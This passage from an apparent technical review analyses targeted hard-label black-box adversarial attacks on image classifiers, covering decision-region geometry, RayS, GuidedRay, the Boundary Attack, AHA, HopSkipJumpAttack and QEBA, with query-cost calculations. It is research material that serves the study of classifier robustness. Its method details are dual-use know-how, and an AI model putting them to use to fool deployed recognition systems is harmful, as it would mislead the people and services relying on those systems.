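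Yuan and colleagues also tested target-picture directions at a single distance, and 42.7%, 37.9% and 47.2% gave the target label on the three datasets. These rates are hard to reconcile with the scan, because one point on a ray should not succeed more often than a fine scan of the same ray, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain the difference. Part of the reason may be that their formula for the scan cuts colour values off at 0 and 1, while their formula for the single test does not. The comparison between target and non-target pictures is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, since both used the same scan.

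### Wide near the target, thin near the source

Swaminathan and Akgün designed their attack around the idea that the target region is wide near an ordinary target-class picture and narrow near the source. In the linear example, too, the attacker has less room to change the picture as it gets closer to the source. Suppose an ordinary dalmatian picture lies at u = 30, v = 40. The nearest point with another label is 27 away, so even large random changes keep the dalmatian label. This margin is 12 halfway to the source, 3 at u = 6, v = 8, and zero at the corner.

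Several studies support the view that some regions are wide. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that 89% of the straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ship pictures in a test set stayed inside the "ship" region. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) found that, on ImageNet, a random mixture of two pictures from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time. Mixtures of five or more usually did not, so the regions are not convex, meaning they have dents or gaps between their ordinary members.

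Calling the target region "isolated" is harder to defend if the word means cut off. Fawzi and colleagues also took pictures of other classes, altered them slightly until the network returned the target class, and looked for a path inside the target region from each altered picture to an ordinary picture of the target class. They found a nearly straight path for all 1,000 pairs. The successful pictures near a source image therefore seem to belong to the same connected region as the ordinary ones. However, they could check only sampled points along each path, so they could have missed a very thin gap.

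A connected region might still have holes. To test for them, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four pictures of the same class into a closed loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the class, using the network's gradients to move stray points back inside. They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet networks, at a resolution of half a grey level. In a control region with an artificial hole, the procedure correctly failed when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but it missed holes half that size.

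These loops run between pictures that the network already assigns to the class, so they mainly test the middle of the region. They reveal little about how thick the region is near a picture of something else, which is what matters to a targeted attacker.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) started from a picture of one class and moved towards pictures of other classes while keeping the network confident in the original class. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the starting picture to each endpoint. The study describes the resulting shape as a star with an extraordinarily large number of limbs, perhaps as many as there are pictures in all the other classes. If target regions generally have this shape, a limb passes close to almost any source image, and a label-only attacker would have to find that limb and stay inside it. The straight-line result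 does not show how thick the limbs are.

Measurements by Fawzi and colleagues in 2017 may explain why a target-class picture is a reliable starting point but a poor guide to the shortest route. They measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and found it almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Many of the curved directions were shared between pictures, and noise along them changed the label much more readily than noise in other directions. They then measured what fraction of a change's total length lay within 200 of these shared directions. It was 0.25 for random noise, 0.60 to 0.64 for adversarial changes, and about 0.10 for the difference between two ordinary pictures.

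So the straight line from a source image to a target-class picture runs mostly in directions the network is not very sensitive to. It eventually reaches the target region, but a much shorter change probably uses the sensitive directions. These tests measured the nearest boundary with any wrong class on two small networks, so the proportions could differ for a chosen target.

### Easy and hard target classes

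Narrowness doesn't seem to belong to the target region alone, because early tests on handwritten digits don't show the same classes being hard to reach from every source. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 1 and 7 were very hard targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), the easiest targets were 2, 8 and 3, and turning a 1 into a 0 succeeded in only 0.1% of cases. Only 8 was among the easiest targets in both. The networks and attacks differed, so the ranking probably depends on them as well as on the digits.

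Similarity between the two classes explains part of the variation. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) counted how many queries an attack that draws scratches on the picture needed for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Pictures of deer were the easiest to attack, and pictures of cars and trucks were the hardest. Some target classes were also harder to reach than others. More similar pairs tended to be easier, but distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree by meaning, did not account for the whole pattern. Two classes may be similar for a network because their pictures share a background or texture, which WordNet leaves out.

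Some targets seem hard for many networks. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text, as a surrogate and tested the resulting changes on five CIFAR-100 networks. Across these networks, the success rate was 85.0% to 95.6% when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% to 26.5% when it was "road". The study suggests that networks recognise some classes by colours or broad, smooth features that a small change can't easily imitate. This attack doesn't search with labels, so its success rates don't measure how many rays reach the "road" region or how thin that region is. But they do show that an average over random targets can combine classes for which an attack usually succeeds with classes for which it usually fails.

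### From narrowness to query cost

A target region must satisfy K − 1 conditions, so it is no larger than the region covered by all the wrong labels together, but the number of conditions doesn't determine how much smaller it is. The usual argument for why targeted attacks need more queries assumes that so many conditions must make the region small. In the linear example, the "bus" condition added no difficulty for the attacker, because "dalmatian" was already ahead of "bus". Most of the 999 conditions on ImageNet may be like this for a given picture, and only the few close competitors would shape the region near it.

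The argument then assumes that a small region lies on few rays from the source. Whether it does also depends on its distance and on how the attacker chooses directions. When Yuan and colleagues changed only the second picture, the ImageNet hit rate rose from 0.52% to 10.1%, although the target regions stayed the same.

If few rays reach the region, an attacker who tries rays one by one should need many queries to find one that does. Results for RayS, a 2020 method that searches sign directions by reversing blocks of signs, support this. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on an ImageNet network with 5,000 queries, its untargeted version succeeded in 93.4% of trials at an l-infinity bound of 0.03. Its targeted version failed in all 1,000 trials, even at the much looser bound of 0.2.

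The two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, make a cleaner comparison because their images are the same size and the bounds were the same for both. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, untargeted RayS improved from 54.1% to 74.3%, while targeted RayS fell from 38.9% to 3.0%. One would expect this, because each extra class adds a region to the union where an untargeted attack succeeds, and adds a competitor that the target class must beat to the intersection of conditions for a targeted attack. The lower accuracy of the CIFAR-100 network may also have helped the untargeted attack.

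But RayS starts without a picture of the target class, and an attacker who has one doesn't need to search for a first ray. In the same ImageNet tests, HopSkipJumpAttack started from such a picture and succeeded in 35.5% of targeted trials at a bound of 0.2, compared with 19.2% of untargeted trials at 0.03. The shape of the target region alone therefore can't explain why RayS failed completely. These rates don't show that targeted attacks are easier in general, because the looser bound made the targeted task easier.

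If an attacker starts inside the target region, any extra queries must come from refinement. The argument is that the region is thin or sharply cornered near the source, so random tests nearly always give the same answer and estimates of the normal become unreliable. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues plotted flat slices through the boundaries of three classifiers and found curves that were nearly straight except for corners where the boundaries of two classes met. But those plots show the edge of the source class, and not how many classes meet at the points where targeted attacks end up. If that number is usually one or two, corners would add few queries.

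Distance could also explain many of the queries used in refinement, as it could for OPT's targeted results on ImageNet. A targeted attacker who starts from an unrelated photograph would need many steps even if the boundary were flat. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare targeted and untargeted runs that start equally far from the source and have equally distant boundaries. Yuan and colleagues' success rates do not allow that comparison, because the starting points and the bounds both differ.

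## Finding a first route into the target class

Before an attacker can refine an image, they need one that the classifier already gives a label they want. An untargeted attacker can find one easily, because any incorrect label will do. Brendel and colleagues start the untargeted Boundary Attack from noise, drawing every colour value at random between 0 and 255 and drawing again if the classifier returns the correct class.

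A targeted attack can start from random noise only if the classifier gives that noise the target label. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, finding such noise would take about 1,000 tries on average if the network spread its labels evenly over noise images. If the network gave most noise the same few labels, the search would be hopeless for nearly every other target. Brendel and colleagues therefore start targeted runs from any image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a similar first stage as usual, in which the attacker tries noise or other images until one has the target label, then runs a binary search between that image and the source.

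This starting point assumes that the attacker has a reference image from the target class. The assumption is easy to meet for "dalmatian", since anyone can find a photograph of a dalmatian and confirm its label with one query. It is much harder to meet if the target is, for example, a private person in a face recogniser, or a class whose name means nothing to an outsider. Yuan and colleagues take their reference images from the same benchmark collections as the source images, and an outsider's own photographs might be less typical of the class.

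### Starting from a point or from a direction

The simplest way to start is with a reference image that the model already assigns to the target class. HopSkipJumpAttack searches between this image and the source image until it reaches the decision boundary. Because the reference already has the target label, the search always yields a starting point in the target class. The drawback is that point's distance from the source image, since the reference is an unrelated photograph.

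The attacker can instead start from a direction. The straight line to the reference is a safe choice, but an attacker who wants a small l-infinity distance may prefer a sign direction, even though that direction may miss the target region.

An example invented for this report uses pictures with only three colour values. The source is (0.2, 0.6, 0.5) and the reference is (0.8, 0.5, 0.4), so the signs of the differences are +, − and −. Moving each value by 0.36 in its sign's direction gives (0.56, 0.24, 0.14), which is as far from the source in l2 distance as the reference is. The largest single change falls from 0.6 to 0.36, but the second and third values, which barely differ between the source and the reference, now also change by 0.36, and the new picture may not have the target label. In general, no change of a given l2 size has a smaller l-infinity distance than one along a sign direction,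 but the attacker is no longer certain to reach the target class.

The l-infinity version of HopSkipJumpAttack avoids the risk. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the attack limits how far each value may be from the source and searches over that limit. A loose limit leaves the reference picture unchanged, but under a very tight one almost every value has moved from the source by the full amount allowed, so the picture lies close to the sign direction. The attack can therefore tighten the limit only as long as the model still predicts the target label.

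### Choosing among several target photographs

An attacker with several references can pick the best one to start from. *CGBA*, which introduces a hard-label attack for l2 distance, does this using points as references. The attacker finds the boundary on the line to the first reference, then checks the line to each other reference with one query at the best distance so far, as Sign-OPT does for a new direction. The attacker runs a binary search only on lines that pass this check.

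Most of the references cost only a single query. If fifty photographs come in random order, the second has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third one in three, and so on, which adds up to about 3.5 further searches. At 20 queries per search, choosing among fifty costs about 120 queries more than using the first, compared with 980 for a full search on each of the other 49. (This report's calculation assumes that each line crosses the boundary only once. Twenty queries narrow a distance of 100 down to 0.0001.)

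On three ImageNet networks, *CGBA* found a much better first boundary point with fifty reference images than with one, and the attacks performed notably better afterwards. The line from the source image to each reference reaches the target region, so the attacker only has to choose the shortest route. A sign direction may not reach that region, so an attacker using sign directions must first find one that does.

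### RayS and its white pictures

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches over directions whose entries are all +1 or −1 instead of estimating gradients. Chen and Gu chose these directions because white-box attacks with an l-infinity limit mostly end up changing every colour value by the full amount allowed. An image with d colour values has 2^d such directions, too many to try, so RayS improves one direction step by step.

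RayS starts with a direction whose entries are all +1. It first reverses the whole direction, then each half, each quarter, each eighth and so on, keeping a reversal only if it shortens the boundary radius. It reverses whole blocks because the gradient tends to have similar values at neighbouring pixels. Here too, RayS tests each new direction with one query at the best radius so far and drops those that fail.

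Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, a simpler version of RayS that reverses one entry at a time ends at a direction that no single reversal can improve. Confirming this on an ImageNet picture would take at least 150,528 queries, one for each value, so real attacks stop well before the guarantee applies. RayS still succeeded in 99.8% of untargeted trials against an ImageNet ResNet-50, with a bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, compared with 36.0% for Sign-OPT and 19.9% for HopSkipJumpAttack. Chen and Gu note that Sign-OPT was designed for l2 distance, which puts it at a disadvantage here.

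Chen and Gu report no targeted results, and RayS starts in a way that suits targeted attacks badly. Until RayS finds a successful image, its best radius is infinite. Colour values can't go past 0 or 1, so at an infinite radius every +1 in the direction becomes 1 and every −1 becomes 0, whatever the source image was. This works for untargeted attacks because almost any such picture gets a wrong label. In a targeted attack, these pictures usually lack the target label, so RayS keeps its original direction, and each further query is a white picture with one block of values set to zero. The blocks keep shrinking, and by the 5,000th query only about 37 of the 150,528 values differ from plain white (calculated for this report from Chen and Gu's rule).

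Figures from Yuan and colleagues fit this account. They measured how similar a set of directions is by averaging the cosine between pairs, where a cosine of 0 means that two directions agree on half their entries. They report an average of 0.8536 for 200 RayS directions on CIFAR-10. Calculating the same average for the first 200 one-block reversals of an all-plus direction also gives 0.8536.

Yuan and colleagues then gave RayS 10,000 queries to find any direction that reached a randomly chosen target class. It succeeded in 41.6% of trials on CIFAR-10, 13.5% on CIFAR-100 and 0% on ImageNet. If the source plays no part until the first success, whether RayS reaches the target class depends only on which class it is. The CIFAR-10 rate is about what one would expect if these block pictures received four of the ten possible labels. The successful CIFAR-10 trials also needed only about 20 queries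 on average to reach the target class (calculated for this report from the reported averages), while the others had not reached it after 10,000.

RayS also misses routes along its own directions, because until its first success it tests only the far end of each ray. When Yuan and colleagues tested 200 distances along each of 200 RayS directions, they found at least one route to the target in 72% of trials on CIFAR-10, 38% on CIFAR-100 and 6% on ImageNet. RayS itself had a lower success rate on all three datasets, despite trying far more directions. Its complete failure on ImageNet is therefore weaker evidence for narrow target regions than it first appears.

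### GuidedRay

Yuan and colleagues' method, GuidedRay, keeps the sign directions and the block reversals but starts the search differently. The attacker takes a reference image from the target class and randomly alters it by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and enlarging it, or changing its colours, then compares the altered image with the source and keeps only the sign of each difference.

The attacker uses one query to decide whether to keep the direction. They move every value by the root-mean-square difference between the altered picture and the source, as in the three-value example, and submit the result. If the classifier returns the target class, the attacker finds the boundary radius by binary search, then refines the direction with block reversals. Otherwise, the attacker discards the direction and, if any queries remain, alters a reference again.

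This test can reject a good direction, because the ray may meet the target region at another distance. Yuan and colleagues accept these mistaken rejections so they can try more directions.

The table gives their results for initialisation alone, with a limit of 10,000 queries. They averaged the queries over all trials, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. The last column, calculated for this report, excludes the failures.

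| Dataset | Method | Trials that found a first direction | Average queries in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RayS | 41.6% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay, one reference | 90.6% | 389 |
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay, ten references | 98.5% | 187 |
| CIFAR-100 | RayS | 13.5% | 2,405 |
| CIFAR-100 | GuidedRay, one reference | 41.2% | 961 |
| CIFAR-100 | GuidedRay, ten references | 61.3% | 1,091 |
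| ImageNet | RayS | 0% | – |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay, one reference | 42.0% | 1,105 |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay, ten references | 75.1% | 1,064 |

Even with a photograph of the target class, GuidedRay found no working sign direction in 58% of ImageNet trials. The same photograph would have given HopSkipJumpAttack a valid starting point in every trial.

On ImageNet, most of the difficulty is in finding the first direction. With one reference, GuidedRay found a first direction in 42.0% of trials using 10,000 queries, and finished within the bound of 0.2 in 40.2% using only 5,000. With ten references, the two rates were 75.1% and 71.4%. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, where the bound is 0.03. The rates there were 41.2% and 30.4% with one reference, so more of the attacks found a first direction but then failed to get within the bound.

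A good start seems to matter more than the exact way of refining it. In two further tests, Yuan and colleagues replaced the orderly block reversals with reversals of random blocks. On CIFAR-10, the success rate at 5,000 queries fell from 81.0% to 69.5%, still far above the 38.9% of RayS with its own start. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 30.4% to 23.2%, compared with 3.0% for RayS.

In the other test, on CIFAR-100, they gave RayS a single sign direction built from the target photograph. This helped only modestly, which they take as evidence that GuidedRay's gain comes mainly from generating and screening many directions. The comparison may put RayS at a greater disadvantage than they intended. If this version also began with an infinite radius, it would still have tested only the far end of each ray, and could have missed a direction that reached the target class at a smaller radius.

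This kind of start helps much less in an untargeted attack, where GuidedRay uses noisy copies of the source instead of references. On ImageNet with 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded in 93.9% of untargeted trials and RayS in 93.4%.

### Why varied directions help

Yuan and colleagues argue that the directions should differ from one another as well as point towards the target. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by building many directions from target-class images and grouping them by how many of their signs differed from the first reference's direction. They scanned every direction at 200 distances and averaged the results over 100 trials.

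| Signs that differ from the first direction | Average cosine between pairs | Directions that reach the target | Sets with at least one such direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 0.91 | 38.1% | 73% |
| 25.8% | 0.50 | 39.4% | 92% |
| 42.7% | 0.32 | 40.3% | 98% |

The varied directions were hardly better individually, at 40.3% compared with 38.1%. They helped because they didn't all fail together. If one direction misses the target region, another that shares 97% of its signs will probably miss it too, so 200 near-copies amount to only a few independent attempts. If failures were independent, ten directions with a 38.1% chance each would have a 99% chance of including at least one that works (calculated for this report).

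The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of variety. Yuan and colleagues made some directions by adding noise to the first reference, and others by mixing it with a second target photograph or using another photograph instead. The most varied group probably contains many directions that use another photograph, so part of its advantage may come from having more references. When they compared ways of altering a single reference in the full attack, colour changes were the best individual alteration on all three datasets, but a random mixture of the four alterations did better on ImageNet.

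On the larger datasets, sets of varied directions contained a working one in only 50% of trials on CIFAR-100 and 55% on ImageNet. A single direction built from an ImageNet target picture works about 10% of the time. If 200 such directions succeeded or failed independently, all of them would fail in about one in two billion sets, yet 45 of the 100 ImageNet sets failed. This calculation assumes that the 10% rate also holds for varied directions, but Yuan and colleagues report a separate rate for those only on CIFAR-10. Their description doesn't make entirely clear whether each set held 200 directions or only 40, but at least one of 40 independent directions would still work 98.6% of the time.

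The share of directions that work must therefore vary widely between trials, even though it averages 10%. If all the working directions belonged to the 55% of sets that had any, the rate would be about 18% in those sets and zero in the rest. Some combinations of source image and target class are much harder than average, and for these, trying more directions of the same kind may never succeed.

Some of the difficulty comes from the particular reference. Using ten references instead of one raised the share of ImageNet trials that found a first direction from 42.0% to 75.1%. The source images and targets were the same in both cases if Yuan and colleagues reused their trials. The remaining quarter failed even with ten references and 10,000 queries, so those pairs are hard for sign directions in particular.

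### How many references are worth having

Using more reference photographs also raised the final success rate. On ImageNet with 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded in 40.2% of trials with one reference, 57.9% with three, 66.7% with five, 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with thirty. Going from one reference to three added almost 18 percentage points, while going from ten to thirty added six.

The gains were smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, success rose from 81.0% with one reference to 91.1% with ten, and on CIFAR-100 from 30.4% with one to 49.1% with fifty. CIFAR-10 had little room for improvement because one reference already gave a first direction in nine trials out of ten. With 500 queries on CIFAR-10, ten references succeeded slightly less often than three (15.3% versus 17.1%), a difference small enough to be chance.

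Confirming the labels of thirty reference photographs would take only 30 of the 5,000 queries. But the photographs give the attacker more information, so a success rate of 77.4% with thirty of them shouldn't be compared with another method's result with one. *CGBA*'s selection procedure suggests that methods that start from a point could also benefit from the extra photographs.

### A conflict in the acceptance rates

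On all three datasets, the one-query test accepted more of the directions built from unaltered references than the full scan did, even though the scan should find nearly everything a single query finds. The difference was largest on ImageNet, where the one-query test accepted 47.2% and the full scan accepted 10.1%.

Chance can't explain the difference. Both experiments used 5,000 pairs, which leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point on each rate, and the ImageNet rates differ by 37 points. The gaps in the scan, which tested distances 0.005 apart, can't explain it either. The one-query test would have to land repeatedly in slices of the target region thin enough to fall between the distances the scan tested.

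A more plausible cause is that the formula for the one-query test, unlike the scan, doesn't limit colour values to between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Without that limit, many values would fall outside the range, and the network might give the target label to an invalid image. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether they limited the values in practice.

GuidedRay's initialisation results fit the scan better. If 47.2% of unaltered ImageNet references passed on the first query, GuidedRay should get started in at least about that share of trials, usually at once. It got started in 42.0% of them within 10,000 queries, and those trials took about 1,100 queries on average. The comparison isn't exact, because GuidedRay always alters the reference first, but light noise or a small colour change should leave most signs unchanged.

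The conflict doesn't affect the measured success rates of the whole attack, but it leaves unclear how many working directions the one-query test rejects. Normally this could be calculated from the ratio of the two rates, but here the test appears to accept more working directions than exist.

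## Following the boundary by random steps and estimated normals

Once the attacker has an image on the edge of the target region, they move it along the decision boundary to bring it closer to the source image. They can try small random moves and keep those that bring the image closer without losing the target label, as in the Boundary Attack, or use a batch of queries to estimate the boundary's normal and then take one long step, as in HopSkipJumpAttack.

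### The Boundary Attack

In each round of the Boundary Attack, the attacker moves the picture a short way in a random direction, then adjusts it to be exactly as far from the source as before. If the classifier still returns the target label, the attacker takes a small step straight towards the source and queries again. If either query returns a different label, the attacker goes back to the old picture and draws another random direction.

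The attacker also adjusts the length of both steps. Brendel and colleagues expect about half of the sideways steps to keep the label when the boundary is flat. The attacker shortens the sideways step if far fewer do, and lengthens it otherwise. The attacker also shortens the inward step when it fails too often and lengthens it when it mostly succeeds. The attack has converged when the inward step is close to zero.

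An example made up for this report shows why this takes so many queries. Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point is 1 away from the source, and the current picture is on the boundary, 80 away from the source. A sideways step of 1% is 0.8 long, but in an ImageNet picture only about 1/388 of a random step runs along the normal. A typical successful step therefore gets only 0.002 past the boundary. The picture can then move about 0.16 toward the source before it crosses back, which shortens the distance by 0.2%. The gain shrinks as the picture gets closer to the source.

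The Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries per picture in Brendel and colleagues' untargeted runs on ResNet-50. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack ran the network 16,000 times and computed as many gradients. The Boundary Attack's changes were typically about a third shorter than Carlini and Wagner's, so an attacker who could make that many queries needed only labels to find very small changes. Finding changes that were merely hard to see took far fewer queries.

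With so many queries, the results depend mostly on the distance to the target region, and much less on how hard that region is to search. Targeted changes were 1.3 times as long as untargeted ones on handwritten digits, 2.4 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 times on VGG-19, an ImageNet network (calculated for this report from the median squared distances). The targeted changes were at most about a third longer than those of the white-box attack, so these runs had probably almost converged.

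### Why thin regions and corners shrink the steps

Now suppose that the target region in the example is a flat sheet only 0.001 thick. A sideways step of 0.8 typically moves 0.002 across the sheet, so from one face it often lands beyond the other. Only about 19% of such steps keep the target label. The attacker has to cut the step to about 0.2 to bring the share back to 47%, and the inward step then shrinks to a quarter as well. (Both percentages were calculated for this report.)

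A corner looks the same at every scale, so shortening the steps doesn't change the share that stay inside, which is a quarter for two faces at right angles. The tuning rule therefore keeps shortening them. In practice the picture is rarely exactly at the corner, and the share recovers once the steps are short compared with the distance to the second face. But that distance shrinks as the attack moves into the corner, so the steps keep getting shorter.

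The attack may then stop even though a smaller change exists in another part of the target region. When Brendel and colleagues repeated an untargeted attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at basically two solutions. Both were about equally far from the source, so it mattered little which one a run reached. A targeted run in a region with many corners might stop at a solution much farther away than the best one, but they did not repeat this test for a chosen target.

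### AHA: learning from earlier steps

The Boundary Attack throws away nearly everything it learns from a rejected step. Li, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Aha! Adaptive History-driven Attack for Decision-based Black-box Models*, keep that information. Their attack, AHA, draws each new random direction around a running average of earlier ones. After a success, the average moves slightly towards the direction just used, and after a failure it moves slightly towards the opposite direction:

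μ ← (1 − γ)μ + γη after a success, and μ ← (1 − γ)μ − γη after a failure.

Here μ is the running average, η is the latest direction and γ is 0.01. After 100 further queries, an old answer has about 37% of its original weight. The method relies on the boundary being nearly flat, because then a direction that has just worked will probably work again from the next point.

AHA also changes how the attacker sets the inward step. The attacker compares how much closer the picture came to the source with how much closer it should have come if the step had succeeded, and adjusts the step every 30 queries, so it uses more information than the success rate alone. AHA accepts a picture with the target label even if it is farther from the source, because this may help the attack escape a dead end.

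In targeted tests on 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures, AHA reached a mean l2 distance of 6.2 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, compared with 12.0 for HopSkipJumpAttack. AHA's mean distance was 7.5 when it learned only from successful queries and 7.0 when it learned only from failed ones. Fewer than 30% of the queries succeeded, so the attacker had more failures to learn from.

Most of AHA's advantage over HopSkipJumpAttack, though, came from using smooth noise, which it makes by sampling its directions as small images and enlarging them. Without this, its mean distance was 10.8, only about 10% lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's.

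### HopSkipJumpAttack step by step

AHA's running average is a rough estimate of the boundary's normal, built up as the picture changes, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack keeps the picture fixed while it estimates the normal.

The attacker starts from a picture xₜ on the boundary and draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1. For each one, they submit the picture a tiny distance δ away in that direction, which is called a probe. The estimate of the normal is

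(1/B) · Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is +1 if the probe has the target label and −1 if it does not. A probe that lands in the target region counts in favour of its direction, and one that misses counts against it. The parts of the directions that run along the boundary are random and partly cancel, while the parts that point into the target region add up.

The attacker then takes a long step along the estimated normal. In round t, Chen and colleagues first try a step of 1/√t times the current distance from the source. If the new picture doesn't have the target label, the attacker halves the step until it does. A binary search on the straight line to the source then brings the picture back to the boundary, which takes about 26 queries for an ImageNet picture. Some later methods follow a semicircular path instead of stepping out along the normal and returning in a straight line.

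For l-infinity distances, the attacker uses only the sign of each value in the estimate and moves every colour value by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues also subtract the average answer from each answer. The estimate becomes

(1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b,

where φ̄ is the average of the B answers. If 90 of 100 probes miss, the plain formula is mostly a sum of random directions with a minus sign. Subtracting the average gives the ten hits more weight and the 90 misses less, so the estimate is less noisy.

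Their theorem about the estimate assumes that the gradient of S, the target class's score minus the highest other score, changes at a limited rate near the boundary point. If L is that rate, the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²).

The error term grows with (δd)², so Chen and colleagues make δ proportional to 1/d. The theorem covers only the average over infinitely many sets of probes, so it doesn't bound the error of one estimate from 100 probes. Its assumption also fails where two competing classes tie and S has a crease.

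The convergence proof covers steps of t^(−q) times the current distance, with q strictly between ½ and 1. The algorithm uses q = ½, which is just outside that range.

### How well 100 probes find the normal

On a flat boundary, the accuracy of the estimate follows from simple averages. Each probe contributes about √(2/πd) along the true normal and almost 1 in some other direction. The contributions along the normal add up to B√(2/πd), while the others partly cancel and grow only as √B. The cosine between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

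√(2B / (2B + πd)).

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the boundary is sharp, the labels are noise-free and the picture lies exactly on the boundary. The table was calculated for this report under those assumptions, for an ImageNet picture with d = 150,528.

| Probes | Expected cosine | Angle from the true normal |
|---|---|---|
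| 100 | 0.02 | 88.8° |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 86.3° |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 78.4° |
| 79,000 | 0.50 | 60° |

Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes 59,000 queries according to the formula given earlier for Sign-OPT. The two formulas agree closely for small numbers of probes but differ here because independent random directions overlap slightly, so each new probe repeats a little of what the attacker already knows.

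HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100√t probes in round t, or 100 in the first round, 141 in the second and 224 in the fifth. Including the binary searches and one test of each long step, five rounds take about 1,000 queries. 5,000 queries are enough for 16 rounds, and 20,000 are enough for 42 (calculated for this report, assuming that no step needs halving). Even in the 42nd round, the expected cosine between the estimated and true normals is about 0.05.

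The guide in the l-infinity version sounds even weaker. With a cosine of 0.02, only about 50.7% of the estimate's signs would be right, if the true normal's values follow a bell curve.

But a poor estimate can still be useful when the picture is far away. Suppose the flat boundary is again at distance 1 and the picture is at 80. The first long step is also 80 and has a cosine of 0.02, so it takes the picture about 1.6 past the boundary. The rest of the step runs sideways and increases the distance from the source to about 113. The picture is now about 2.6 times as far out along the normal as the boundary is, so the binary search can shrink the whole change by that factor, to a distance of about 43 (again calculated for this report, ignoring the limits on colour values).

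A single round of about 130 queries has therefore nearly halved the distance. The Boundary Attack would need more than 300 successful rounds to do the same. Each round helps less as the picture approaches the source, because the sideways part of the step then outweighs the small gain along the normal. As a result, the steps have to get shorter and the estimates more accurate.

### Probing in a smaller subspace

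The attacker can improve the cosine without extra probes by searching fewer dimensions. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the steps of HopSkipJumpAttack but draws all the probes from a chosen n-dimensional subspace. Most of its tests use n = 9,408, one sixteenth of the number of dimensions in an ImageNet picture.

What matters is how much of the true normal lies in the subspace. Li, Xu and colleagues call this ρ, the length of the normal's projection onto the subspace divided by its full length. They prove that, for probes at right angles to one another, the expected cosine is at most

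c · ρ · √(B/n),

where c is between 2/π and 1. On a flat boundary, c is about 0.80.

A subspace chosen at random gives no improvement. It has one sixteenth of the dimensions, so √(B/n) is four times as large, but it contains only about a quarter of the normal's length, and the two effects cancel. A subspace helps only if it contains more of the normal than a random one of the same size would.

Li, Xu and colleagues therefore use knowledge of typical gradients. One version samples small images and enlarges them smoothly, because gradients are often similar at neighbouring pixels. Another uses only the broad, slowly varying patterns that image compression preserves. A third takes the main patterns from the gradients of other networks, so it uses more outside knowledge than the others.

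They report ρ = 0.5 for a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions. With 100 probes, this would raise the cosine from 0.02 to about 0.04 on a flat boundary (calculated for this report). The attacker would need four times as many probes to get the same improvement in the full space. The cosine of about 0.06 given by Li, Xu and colleagues can't be right for these values, because their own formula gives at most 0.052.

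However, the estimate can't point outside the subspace. If ρ is 0.5, the cosine can never exceed 0.5, no matter how many probes are used. On a flat boundary, full-space probing would overtake subspace probing only at about 59,000 probes per estimate (also calculated for this report), far more than HopSkipJumpAttack uses, so the subspace is the better choice for any single step.

The restriction matters more at the end of an attack. The shortest change within the subspace that reaches a flat boundary is 1/ρ times as long as the shortest unrestricted change, or twice as long when ρ is 0.5. The initial difference between the two photographs isn't restricted to the subspace, but each binary search shrinks it, so steps in the subspace make up more and more of the total change.

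In Li, Xu and colleagues' own targeted tests on a ResNet-18, using 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures, all three versions of QEBA did better than HopSkipJumpAttack. At an l2 bound of about 12, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded in 16% of trials after 5,000 queries, and QEBA in 36% to 42%. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack reached 84% and QEBA 96% to 98%. At a bound of about 3.9, these rates fell to 28% for HopSkipJumpAttack and 66% to 70% for QEBA, so the subspace still helped when the changes were quite small.

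Li, Ji and colleagues found a less favourable result for QEBA when they tested it against AHA. On ResNet-50, QEBA came closer to the source early on, but after 20,000 queries its mean distance was 12.1, almost the same as HopSkipJumpAttack's 12.0. At a bound of about 12, it succeeded less often (57%, against 65%). They conclude that the subspace speeds up the attack but worsens its final results.

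Their other tests don't support such a general conclusion. On Inception-V3, another ImageNet network, QEBA did much better, at 19.8 compared with 32.1. Using the smaller space also improved AHA from 10.8 to 6.2 on ResNet-50. The loss probably depends on the network and on how close the attack already is to the source. Restricting the search too much does do harm, as when they combined smooth enlargement with a filter for broad patterns and AHA's mean distance rose to 16.2.

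### When the region is thinner than the step

If the target region is thinner than the distance a probe moves across it, many probes will land beyond its far side. Most queries will then return a label other than the target, even though the attacker's current image is at the edge of the region.

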